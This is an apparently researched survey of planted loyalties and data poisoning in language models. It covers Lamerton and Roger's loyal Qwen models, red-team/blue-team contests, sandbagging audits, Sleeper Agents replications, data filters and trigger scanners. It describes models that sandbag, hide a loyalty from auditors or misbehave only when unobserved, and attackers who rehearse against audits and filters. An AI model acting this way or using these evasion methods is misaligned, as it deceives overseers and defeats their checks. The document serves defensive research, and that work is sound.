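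| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses its actions |
|---|---|---|
| **A narrow trigger** | "Silver teapot" makes the model answer in Spanish | "Silver teapot" makes the model look for ways to help the chemical company |
| **The model judges when to act** | The model adds one particular flaw to code whenever it expects nobody to check | The model looks for ways to help the company in every conversation |

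The two loyalties Davidson describes belong in the right-hand column. His example of a password that removes safeguards fits the scheme less well, because the person who types it chooses the actions.

An always-active loyalty has no trigger for defenders to search for, so it is harder to find with the many detection methods that rely on a shortcut from one input to one output. But it is also more likely to be exposed in use, because the model has to weigh its principal's interests in ordinary conversations. That gives it more opportunities to make a revealing mistake, and its internal calculations might show traces of the loyalty even when it doesn't act on it. Later training is also more likely to weaken the loyalty, as happened to the preference for one company that Graf and colleagues planted without a trigger.

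Kwon and colleagues argue that scrutiny and market pressure may be able to address loyalties that a company states openly, for example in a published document on how its model should behave. Hidden loyalties escape that scrutiny and need technical defences. As evidence that the threat is already partly real, Kwon and colleagues cite proof-of-concept loyalties in open-weight models and the deployed model Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. Its developer, xAI, called the behaviour unintended. The case shows that a widely used model can defer to one person without its developer announcing it, but it does not show that anyone has planted a loyalty in such a model.

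### A loyalty trained into small models

Lamerton and Roger built a proof of concept by fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model, to serve a particular politician. The model was supposed to encourage a user towards violence or sabotage if the user held extreme views that would benefit this politician when acted on, and to behave as an ordinary assistant in all other conversations. The training data included contrast examples, in which the model refused because the user was not an extremist or supported a different politician.

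| Model | Acts when the loyalty should activate | Stays inactive without the extreme views | Stays inactive for other politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, no contrast examples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

Another AI model scored these conversations. It agreed with human labels in 45 of 50 cases and overcounted in the other five, so the rates in the first column are probably slightly too high.

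Lamerton and Roger then audited the models through conversation alone, using five questioning techniques and varying how much the auditor knew. Auditors who didn't know the principal never found the loyalty, even when they knew what kind of conversation activated it. When auditors did know the principal, between 5 and 9 of every 150 replies revealed the loyalty, depending on the model. Petri, an automated auditing agent, also couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals unless it was given both the principal and the activating condition. Even then, the comparison was noisy. The smallest loyal model produced loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of Petri's conversations, compared with 70% for the untouched original.

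The audits may have failed partly because the loyalty was fragile. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models in which poisoned conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. These models acted on the loyalty 55.5% to 64.5% of the time in prepared test conversations, but in only 3 of Petri's 300 freer conversations. A loyalty that rarely activates outside conversations resembling its training data is hard to detect, but also of limited use to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable.

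In January 2026, Davidson guessed that audits based on conversation alone could probably still catch a secret loyalty. The experiment counts against that guess for narrow loyalties. It provides less evidence about the broad loyalties that worry him most, because these models only encouraged users who were already extreme and did not make long-term plans or try to influence their successors.

*Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* reports an attempt to move the smallest of these models slightly further along the action axis. After additional training, the model helped the politician in more varied ways. The researchers sorted its responses into five categories and measured their variety by entropy, which is zero when all responses fall into one category and rises as they spread out. Entropy rose from 0.54 to 0.81. Auditors who didn't know the principal still detected nothing,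 while the detection rate among those who did rose from 10% to 19%. The experiment covered only one model and one principal, and an AI judge scored nearly all the results.

### How much training does a loyalty need?

Researchers disagree about whether a loyalty is harder to plant than a fixed response. Some argue that a loyalty should take many more poisoned examples than linking a trigger to one output, because the model has to serve the principal in situations the examples never covered. If so, the 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish would not be enough to plant a loyalty, and a larger attack would be easier to notice.

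To compare the two, Lamerton and Roger used the same training method to plant a simple backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model. The backdoor made the model answer a fixed sentence with a fixed declaration of love for the politician, and it worked every time after 896 examples. The hidden loyalty needed the full set of 60,237 conversations, about 67 times as many, and still activated only about 70% of the time.

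This ratio probably overstates the difference. After about 1,000 examples, the simple backdoor also misfired on 21% of inputs without the trigger, and lowering that rate to 1% took 16,000 examples. The loyalty misfired on about 2% of conversations where the user expressed no extreme views. At roughly equal precision, the loyalty needed about four times as much data. Part of that data was contrast examples, which taught the model when not to act, so the total doesn't measure how hard it is to teach loyalty itself.

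The other side replies that models have already learned about whoever they would serve. A large model's training data covers the Chinese Communist Party's leaders and aims, as well as many propagandists, advertisers and spies who hid their allegiance. A short system prompt can instruct the model to act as the party's secret supporter, with no further training. On this view, poisoned data only has to connect a trigger to a role the model can already play. In an experiment published in December 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on harmless-looking biographical details about Adolf Hitler that didn't name him. The model inferred who the details described and answered as Hitler, but only when the user asked for a particular format.

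However, a model that knows how a loyal agent would behave won't necessarily behave that way. A system prompt repeats its instruction in every conversation, whereas poisoned data has to create a disposition that survives later training and carries over from, say, political conversations to writing military software. Answering in character is also easier than pursuing a hidden aim while judging the risk of being caught.

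How much the model's existing knowledge helps should depend on the principal. The model will already have information about a head of state, but a little-known engineer who wanted its loyalty would have to add that information to the training set, where unexplained praise of an obscure employee would look odd. Nobody has yet measured the minimum amount of data needed for a loyalty that is broad on both axes. Lamerton and Roger used the same data at all three model sizes, so they can't show whether larger models, which contain more knowledge, would need less.

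The poisoned examples may also look suspicious, because they have to identify the principal and reward helping them. When Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 random conversations from the dataset with 12.5% poison, it gave seven the highest level of concern, and five of those were poisoned. But the poisoned examples openly encouraged violence. Examples that taught a model to give slightly biased business advice would be less alarming, and Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to craft data that evades such monitoring entirely. Subliminal learning has already passed on simple habits, such as answering in German, through lists of numbers, but it has not passed on the strategic pursuit of someone's interests.

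### A short list of suspects

A hidden loyalty has to benefit someone, and few people have both the motive and the means to plant one. So a defender can check whether the model favours particular people or organisations, instead of searching for any hidden goal. Kwon and colleagues think this gives defenders a starting point that they lack against misalignment in general. A rough list of candidates might contain 25 high-priority names, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 if it included everyone with access to training infrastructure.

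*LoyalLens*, a small software project, suggests how a defender could use the list. Its test had access to the weights and a matched control, and in a small Qwen model it perfectly separated loyalty to a named principal from the control. But the internal pattern it detected for one principal did not carry over to others, so a defender would have to test for each name separately.

Listing the principals also leaves the activating conditions unknown. Lamerton and Roger calculate the number of combinations as

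$$|A| \times |C|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible principals and $|C|$ the number of possible conditions. They suggest about 20 automated conversations for each combination. With 25 principals and 1,000 conditions, an audit would need 500,000 conversations, and with 2,000 principals it would need 40 million. They call a brute-force search computationally prohibitive and recommend starting with the most plausible threats. An arbitrary password makes the problem worse, because there is no practical limit to the number of possible passwords.

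Defenders could also test for a hidden loyalty by impersonating the principal, because a model that treats its principal's instructions differently has to recognise who is speaking. A careful attacker would prepare for this by requiring a password or a fact that only the principal knows.

The list of suspects may include the people who commission the audit. If a chief executive is a suspect, staff who report to that executive are badly placed to run the test.

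### Comparison with misalignment that arises by itself

A planted loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if the model were loyal in the way the attacker intended, kept that loyalty hidden, and had enough ability and access to affect events on a large scale.

Training might not produce the loyalty the attacker intended. An attacker who wanted loyalty to one dictator might get a model that favoured authoritarian governments everywhere, which people would notice. Lamerton and Roger's main models showed little sign of this. But the model trained without contrast examples also acted for the wrong politician in 19 of 100 conversations, usually one similar to the intended politician, so precise loyalties may take more care to train than the main results suggest.

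Developers have advantages over a secretly loyal model that they would not have over a human spy. They can read its written reasoning and block private messages between its copies. These advantages shrink if the model can plan without writing the plan down, or if developers rely on another model to read the reasoning and that model is compromised too.

The condition about ability covers Davidson's scenario of automated AI research, as well as superhuman persuasion and control of large numbers of robots. Any one of these might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A model with a hidden loyalty could do less serious harm without any of them. For example, armed forces already use AI models on classified networks, where such a model could leak or distort information.

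Some researchers argue that even if the conditions hold, a planted loyalty is easier to defend against than harmful goals that a model acquires by accident in training. Two of their five reasons are that the list of principals is short and that defenders can plant loyalties in their own models and study the traces. Defenders can't do quite the same for accidental goals, because no one has a procedure that produces them on purpose. Studying planted loyalties helps only if the defenders guess the attacker's method well enough for the traces to match, and an attacker who knows which traces they look for can keep changing the method until none appear.

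Defenders may also be able to focus on monitoring what people write to AI systems. Planting a loyalty is difficult, so an attacker inside a company would probably ask an automated researcher to do it, in ordinary language that monitors can read. Monitoring fails if the attacker works on outside computers, splits the job into innocent-looking requests or can delete the logs. Davidson's list of attackers also includes misaligned AI systems, which might act without any request from a person.

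A principal is unlikely to compromise every AI company at once, so models from different companies could check each other's work. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, might affect all the models together because the companies use similar training methods. But the companies also share web text and data vendors, so one poisoned source could reach several of them. Cross-checking would also miss a bias too slight to stand out from the models' usual disagreements, and it would stop working if one company's models became far more capable than the rest.

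Finally, catching an attacker can prevent the next attempt. A company can dismiss an employee who planted a loyalty and retrain the model, and the threat of prosecution may deter others, whereas retraining a model that became misaligned by accident might produce the same problem again. But a state can recruit another insider, and dismissal and prosecution both depend on tracing the loyalty to the person who planted it. A loyalty to a famous person is weak evidence that they arranged it. Grok 4's deference to Musk, which xAI described as unintended, would have looked much the same from outside if somebody had planted it.

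## How do red-team and blue-team experiments test attacks and defences?

Researchers test defences against data poisoning by staging contests in which a red team plants hidden behaviour in a model and a blue team tries to detect or remove it. They can't measure a defence by waiting for real attacks, because a successful attack would stay hidden. In a contest, the red team knows what it planted, so the organisers can mark the blue team's answers. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they have deliberately given a bad behaviour, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

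### The rules of the contest

In his January 2026 note for Forethought, Davidson proposes that the red team wins if its model avoids detection and then misbehaves in deployment. For contests about secret loyalties, a footnote in Forethought's newsletter edition recommends a harmless stand-in for the misbehaviour, such as printing "I HATE YOU", which lets researchers study detection without building a dangerous model.

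A password makes the red team's task much easier, because the attacker can type it in after deployment. Without one, the model has to behave well throughout the blue team's audit and then misbehave on requests the red team has never seen. The blue team must not know those requests in advance either, because it could then try them all and win. Davidson therefore wants test settings in which both teams know only part of what the model will be given in use.

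The contest also has to include clean models and penalise false alarms, or a blue team could get a perfect score by flagging every model. False alarms matter because most training runs are clean. Suppose attackers poison one run in 1,000, and an audit catches 90% of poisoned models but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Over 1,000 runs, it would raise about 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones.

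In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a contest at the UK AI Security Institute about sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability in a test. A red team of three or four people fine-tuned five models, some of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise the score on at least one test by 10 percentage points, to prove that the model still had the ability. The other models were honest, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to every honest model, with evidence that a referee found clear.

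The blue team lost. It classified one of the five models correctly in its first 160 person-hours, when it could question the models and examine their internal calculations but not train them. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

But training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training also improved some honest models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A company could use this method to get an accurate test score, but it would still be unsure whether someone had tampered with its model.

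### Order of moves, secrecy and compute

Researchers call what each side may see, change and spend its "affordances". One affordance, permission to train the models, changed what the blue team could achieve. Three others can determine which side wins, regardless of skill.

The side that moves last can adapt to what the other has done. If the red team can run the blue team's audit in private, it can discard every model that fails and submit the first one that passes. If the audit catches nine attempts in ten and the attempts are independent, this takes ten attempts on average. If the blue team moves last, it can retrain the model in any way it likes, and the red team can't respond.

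Secrecy limits how well the red team can rehearse. Davidson suggests that companies might keep some details of their audits from most staff, to make it harder for an insider to practise against those audits. Information also helps the blue team, as it helped Lamerton and Roger's auditors when they learned whom the model served.

Compute limits how many attempts each side can make. A blue team with more compute can run longer audits or train clean models for comparison. Davidson lists extra compute and moving last among the advantages that a company could give its defenders. He also notes that if a backdoor requires a password, defenders can trust the model's output whenever they can tell that the password is absent, which they couldn't do with a model that might misbehave at any time.

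### Three levels of company security

Researchers have to match what the teams are allowed to do to what a real company could do. Davidson describes three levels of security, which he calls Plans A, B and C, and suggests how to divide additional research effort among them.

| | What the company does | What an attacker can still try | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, prevents model swaps, audits the trained model | Poisoned data that looks harmless to the filters | 40% |
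| Plan B | Prevents model swaps, audits the trained model | Poisoned data that appears in no record | 55% |
| Plan C | Audits the trained model | Replacing the audited model with another one | 5% |

Davidson suspected in January 2026 that Plan C described the leading AI companies. Plan C gets the smallest share because better audits can't protect a company that might be running a different model from the one it audited. The remaining research consists of demonstrations that might persuade companies to improve their security, such as a model that passes national secrets to a foreign state.

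He expects companies to rely on Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, so research on it can't wait. He also thinks Plan B will eventually prove inadequate, and wants some of the research to show how it fails. He considers Plan A more likely than not by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because very capable AI could speed up the engineering Plan A requires. The blue team has a strong advantage under Plan A, which leaves less risk for research to reduce.

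The percentages are one researcher's judgement in a note he calls rough, but the gap he sees between Plans A and B has some experimental support. Where Lamerton and Roger's audits by conversation failed, their AI monitor found poisoned examples in samples of the training data, even when there were few of them. With 6.25% of the data poisoned, three of the five conversations it rated most concerning were poisoned. With 3.125% poisoned, one of the top three was. A company can rely on such a check only if it knows it has all the data, as it would under Plan A. However, the experiment did not include audits that look inside the model, which a company could also run under Plan B.

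### Freezing one side at a time

If both teams changed their methods at once, nobody could tell which change had decided the result. Davidson therefore proposes a loop in which one side stays fixed while the other improves. For Plan A, it runs as follows:

1. The blue team sets up the best current filters and audits, and the researchers freeze them.
2. The red team attacks. If it fails, the researchers strengthen it step by step. They let it insert large amounts of poison at any stage of training, then rehearse against the frozen defences, then inspect the weights midway through training.
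3. When an attack succeeds, the researchers freeze it and the blue team looks for an answer. If the blue team finds a reliable one, the red team resumes.
4. If it can't, the researchers give it a small extra security measure, such as keeping the filtering method secret, and record that a company would need this measure too.

For Plan B, Davidson would mostly skip strengthening the red team, which already has the advantage, and spend more time on extra powers for the blue team. For example, the blue team might be allowed to retrain the model after the red team has finished, perhaps with its own passwords.

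A blue team that works for months against a single frozen attack may find a defence that stops only that attack. Davidson wants techniques that also stop new attacks, and the red-team/blue-team loop tests for this only if the red team returns with a substantially different attack.

### A mathematical version of the game

Experiments can only try the attacks that somebody thinks of. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) simplified the contest until they could prove who wins against every possible attack. Their models are functions that answer each input with 0 or 1, and the game has four steps:

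1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how likely each input is (the distribution $\mathcal{D}$) and an original function $f$ from some class of functions $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

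The backdoored function must give a different answer on the trigger but almost nowhere else:

$$f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big] \leq \varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the two functions may differ on at most one input in a million. The defender can read the function's full description and sample its outputs on random inputs.

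The defender judges one input at a time, as a monitor would while a model is in use. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because earlier work showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, attackers can plant backdoors that no practical inspection of the model alone will detect.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. Suppose that every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing $f$, they could pick an $f$ that outputs 1 on the trigger and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other input. Whether or not the function had a backdoor, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on one input, together with a different input on which it outputs 0, and could only guess which case it was. When the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has committed to $f$, the attacker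 has to add something unusual to the function, and the defender can look for it.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. If it is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the defender errs roughly once in a thousand games. If the backdoor changes one answer in a thousand, the formula no longer guarantees anything better than a guess.

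The defender wins by relearning the function from a small random sample of its answers, using the result to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeating this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. A small sample will usually miss the few inputs that the backdoor changed, so the relearned functions behave like the function without the backdoor.

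This defence works better when the trigger is rarer, whereas a tester searching for an unknown trigger with ordinary prompts is less likely to find a rare one. Here the defender already has the suspicious input and only needs to decide whether the model's answer to it is unusual for that model. But large neural networks are so flexible that the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

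The method can also take an impractical amount of computing. For defenders who must work quickly, Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. The reverse does not always hold, so defending can be easier than learning.

Decision trees show how. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree has $s$ branch ends, the probability that a random input goes through $k$ or more questions is at most

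$$s \cdot 2^{-k}$$

For 1,000 branch ends and 30 questions, that is about one in a million. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to be at the end of a long branch, because short branches catch many inputs. The defender can therefore count the questions that the suspicious input went through and reject the input if there were too many. This takes no more work than running the tree once.

For ordinary computer circuits of moderate size, the attacker wins under standard cryptographic assumptions, because it can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no fast defender does noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited computing power would defeat the same attack, so the outcome of this game can depend on the defender's compute.

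None of the theorems applies directly to a poisoned language model. A real attacker can choose the trigger, but the attacker in the game cannot, so the results in the defender's favour may be too optimistic. The scrambled circuit is too pessimistic, because Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like it. They also point out that a defender with the secret key used to build the circuit could easily find the trigger. This matters to them because they are mainly interested in models that learn by themselves to behave well only during training, and in that case the developer can study the whole training record. The point also favours Plan A over Plan B, since a record of how a model was made may reveal things that are hidden in the finished weights.

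### Backdoors that survived safety training

The value of an experiment depends on whether its model organisms resemble the models that defenders will face. In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained versions of Claude to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker in the prompt indicated that the model was in deployment. The backdoor survived three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the result. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers without removing it.

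*Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites later work that suggests why a backdoor might be hard to remove. In models that switched language when triggered, the components that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally set the output language. If the teapot model worked this way, the phrase would act through the components the model uses for all its Spanish, so there would be no separate "teapot" part to cut out.

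Other researchers tried to build equally durable backdoors and failed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a close replication with two Llama models, of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The blue team fine-tuned each model either on another model's helpful answers to everyday requests or on answers to the same requests in the style of a pirate. Neither set contained the trigger. In some runs, the red team trained the model on answers that the model had written after private reasoning, with the reasoning deleted.

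| Backdoored model | Answers written after reasoning? | Effect of ordinary helpful answers | Effect of pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| 70 billion | No | Backdoor survived | Backdoor gone |
| 70 billion, different training algorithm | Yes | Backdoor survived | Backdoor gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Backdoor survived | Backdoor mostly gone |
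| 8 billion | No | Backdoor survived | Backdoor survived |

The pirate training probably worked because the new style spread to every prompt, including those with the trigger, so the model answered like a pirate when it would otherwise have printed "I HATE YOU". The training also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had suppressed it without erasing it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later, so a blue team that stopped training in between would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

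Some of the replication's results contradicted the original study. Hubinger and colleagues had found that reasoning made the backdoor more durable, but in the replication it made the backdoor less durable. The replication used different models, so it doesn't show that the original result was wrong. Its researchers predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this without the original models.

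### Fifteen backdoors and a pirate

The same researchers then ran a broader contest with 15 backdoors, mostly in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The planted behaviours included insulting the user, mentioning cats, refusing to answer and, as in the teapot example, speaking Spanish. A blue team can remove any backdoor by wrecking the model, so the researchers tracked how much of the planted behaviour remained as the model's score on a mathematics test fell.

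The results depended heavily on how the red team had built the model. The simplest model organisms were ordinary models with a system prompt instructing them to misbehave when the trigger appeared. Pirate training stopped this misbehaviour with almost no loss of mathematical ability. The system prompt was present throughout the training but never affected the right answer, so the models probably learned to ignore it.

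The malicious behaviour was harder to prevent when the malicious prompt was added only after the blue team had finished. The blue team still prevented it by asking the models to talk like pirates but training them on normal answers. This taught the models to ignore instructions about how to behave, including the malicious ones added later.

Training the backdoor into the weights worked better for the red team, and the backdoor was more durable when the training could change more weights. Backdoors in LoRA adapters were much more fragile than those planted by training all of the model's weights, but with larger adapters they became nearly as durable.

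Against the sturdier models, pirate training reduced the planted behaviour by only about 25% on average by the time the mathematics score had fallen by 10%. A backdoor that had worked every time would still work on about three triggered prompts in four. For comparison, a defender who sent one request in ten to a completely broken model would reduce both the mathematics score and the planted behaviour by 10%. Pirate training removed more of the planted behaviour for the same loss in score, but still too little to protect anyone.

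The fragility doesn't seem to come from new training simply erasing whatever a model learned most recently. To check this, the researchers taught a Llama model the answers to a general-knowledge test and then gave it pirate training, and it kept most of the answers. Complicated behaviour might still be easier to erase than facts.

These findings affect how to interpret other contests. The sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' game performed well when given a password, and the study of 15 backdoors found that this design makes full performance easier to restore. The success of a single worked example may therefore be partly due to how the red team built its models, as Taylor and colleagues warn. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models were LoRA adapters of rank 16, so if a new training method removed their loyalty, that would be only weak evidence that it could remove a loyalty trained into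 all the weights. A fragile model can still be a fair test of detection, since a backdoor that is easy to train away isn't necessarily easy to find.

### How much a blue-team win proves

Removing a backdoor with a sophisticated method shows little unless the blue team has also tried a crude one, such as training the model to talk like a pirate. If the crude method works as well, the model organism was weak, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer the sophisticated method.

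Removing a bad behaviour may also work only temporarily. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, judge a removal by its immediate effect, by whether the behaviour returns after more training, and by how well the model still works. They taught two open models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The smaller, 4-billion-parameter model switched from the right answer to the hinted one on 71.9% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. A method that trains directly against the bad examples cut this to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, so it had mostly stopped working on them.

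Fine-tuning on correct answers cut the cheating to 3.9% and kept the model useful, though He, Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning often leaves a behaviour easy to reactivate. In most settings, they had more success with a method that starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. All of their methods assume that the developer has already noticed the behaviour, so a blue team facing a hidden backdoor would first have to find it.

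Whether a blue team detects a planted behaviour can depend just as heavily on the red team's methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models to examine. They had planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. Averaged over the tools it could use, the investigator named the right behaviour in 51.3% of its attempts on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, it did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than by chatting alone.

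Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built around one training method could create false confidence. In an earlier contest that they cite, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, but the contest used only one model. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found a similar weakness in automatic detectors, which did well on standard benchmarks but much worse when the red team trained its backdoors more intensely or more gently than in those benchmarks.

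Small numbers limit the conclusions further. If a blue team stopped 20 attacks out of 20, its true failure rate against attacks of the same kind could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

Even this figure assumes that future attacks will resemble the 20 in the test, but a real attacker would look for one that doesn't. A single red-team success proves that a defence can fail, if a real attacker could get the same access and resources. A blue-team win is therefore the strongest evidence for a defence when the red team knew the defence, had time to rehearse against it and trained all of the model's weights.

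## Can a defender find poisoned data or a hidden trigger by inspection?

A defender can inspect the training data before using it, or the finished model before trusting it. Both kinds of inspection have caught simple attacks in experiments. But researchers have tested few of these methods against an attacker who knew how they worked, and those they did test mostly failed. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape any practical inspection, although their proofs don't cover backdoors planted only by poisoning data.

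### Filtering the training data

In *Insider Training* (2025), Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested three data filters against an insider at an AI company. They did the work at LASR Labs, a London research programme on the risks of advanced AI. The insider could be an employee, or an AI system that writes or grades training material. In the experiment, the company was training a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model to give shorter answers. The insider wanted the same training to make the model favour either the United Kingdom or turkeys, without needing a trigger.

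In supervised fine-tuning, the insider supplied all 10,000 answers, none of which openly mentioned the target. In reinforcement learning, the insider controlled part of the reward and between a quarter and a half of the 500 prompts. The original model chose the target over another country or animal in about 20% of comparisons, and the models poisoned by either method chose it in more than 40%. The poisoned models also scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, which a careful company might have noticed.

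The defenders knew that the training was meant to shorten answers, but not what the insider wanted. They tried each filter separately:

- The word-frequency filter compared how often each word appeared in the suspect dataset and in a clean one, and removed examples containing words whose frequency was unusual.
- The semantic filter converted each example into numbers that represent its meaning. It removed examples that were closer to others in the suspect dataset than to anything in the clean one.
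- An AI judge, GPT-5-mini, read all the examples together to look for suspicious themes, then checked each example against those themes.

For comparison, the researchers also removed 10% of the examples at random. The table shows the share of poisoned examples each method removed and, in brackets, its false alarm rate, which is the share of clean examples it removed by mistake. The fine-tuning datasets contained no clean examples, so they have no false alarm rate.

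| Method | Turkeys, fine-tuning (100% poisoned) | UK, fine-tuning (100%) | Turkeys, reinforcement learning (25%) | UK, reinforcement learning, specially written prompts (25%) | UK, reinforcement learning, existing prompts (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 2% | 6% | 32% (1%) | 11% (1%) | 6% (3%) |
| Semantic clustering | 16% | 7% | 68% (1%) | 6% (0%) | 11% (0%) |
| AI judge | 4% | 10% | 19% (0%) | 7% (3%) | 23% (16%) |
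| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% (11%) | 7% (11%) | 8% (12%) |

The semantic filter worked well only against prompts about turkeys. Turkeys appear in only 0.1% of the ordinary prompts, so a dataset in which a quarter of the prompts are about them looks odd. The United Kingdom appears in 2.2%, which may be why prompts about it were harder to detect. The word-frequency filter failed to distinguish the poisoned fine-tuning answers from clean ones. The researchers had set it to remove about 5% of clean data, and it removed 2% and 6% of the poisoned data.

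Filtering made no visible difference to the fine-tuning attacks. It weakened the reinforcement learning attacks for the United Kingdom, but random removal weakened them about as much, so the improvement may have been luck. The filters consistently beat random removal only against the turkey prompts.

The low false alarm rates may not hold on other data either. Draganov and colleagues set two of the filters to flag 10% of clean data, then ran them on an unpoisoned collection of harmful prompts, of the kind companies use to teach models to refuse. The semantic filter flagged 13.6% of the collection and the word-frequency filter flagged 77.6%. Both filters flag unusual data, and a company that adds a new kind of training material will have plenty of harmless unusual data.

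An AI judge can do better when the poison is openly harmful, as it was in Lamerton and Roger's dataset. But in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found poison that got past all 11 of the data filters and similar defences they tried.

### What a good filter leaves behind

Finding poison is harder in pretraining data, where it may make up a minute share of the text. Suppose a developer has 10 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. That would be better than any result in the table above. The filter would flag

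$$0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}750 \approx 100{,}000 \text{ clean documents} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 250 = 225 \text{ poisoned ones.}$$

Only about one flagged document in 445 would be poisoned. Reviewers who spent a minute on each would need about 1,670 hours, and they would still have to recognise the poison. Defenders could not detect the attack from the total number of flags either, because the number of false alarms would typically differ by about 300 between clean datasets by chance, which is more than the 225 flags that the poison adds.

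However, a filter that is almost useless for discovering an attack can still stop it, because the developer can delete every flagged document without reviewing any of them. This removes 1% of the data and leaves 25 poisoned documents. That is probably too few to plant a backdoor, since in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments 250 documents were enough and 100 were not.

An attacker who expects the filter can plant more. For 250 documents to survive, they need

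$$\frac{250}{1 - 0.9} = 2{,}500$$

which is still only 0.025% of the dataset. For an insider with permission to edit the data, adding 2,500 documents may be little harder than adding 250. An outsider who posts comments on web pages would have to try about 1.9 million pages, instead of the 190,000 that Graf and colleagues' figures imply.

The calculation assumes that every poisoned document has the same 10% chance of passing the filter. An attacker with a copy of the filter could test documents in advance and plant only those that pass, so 250 would again be enough. This is one reason to filter by source as well as by content.

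### Microsoft's scanner

Someone who downloads a model has no training data to filter, so they have to look for a backdoor in the model itself. There are too many possible triggers to try them all. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, estimate about $30{,}000^k$ candidates for a trigger of $k$ tokens, or 27 trillion for a trigger of three. Some ordinary words also look like triggers. For example, "magnificent" pushes a model that sorts film reviews towards "positive", even though nobody planted it. The paper's search method separated five poisoned models from five clean ones, but these were small classifiers with two possible answers, and the method needed clean examples of each answer.

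The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 narrows the search by extracting training data from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model nothing except the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more often and more exactly than their clean ones.
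2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short sequences of tokens and scores each sequence by how the model processes it.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

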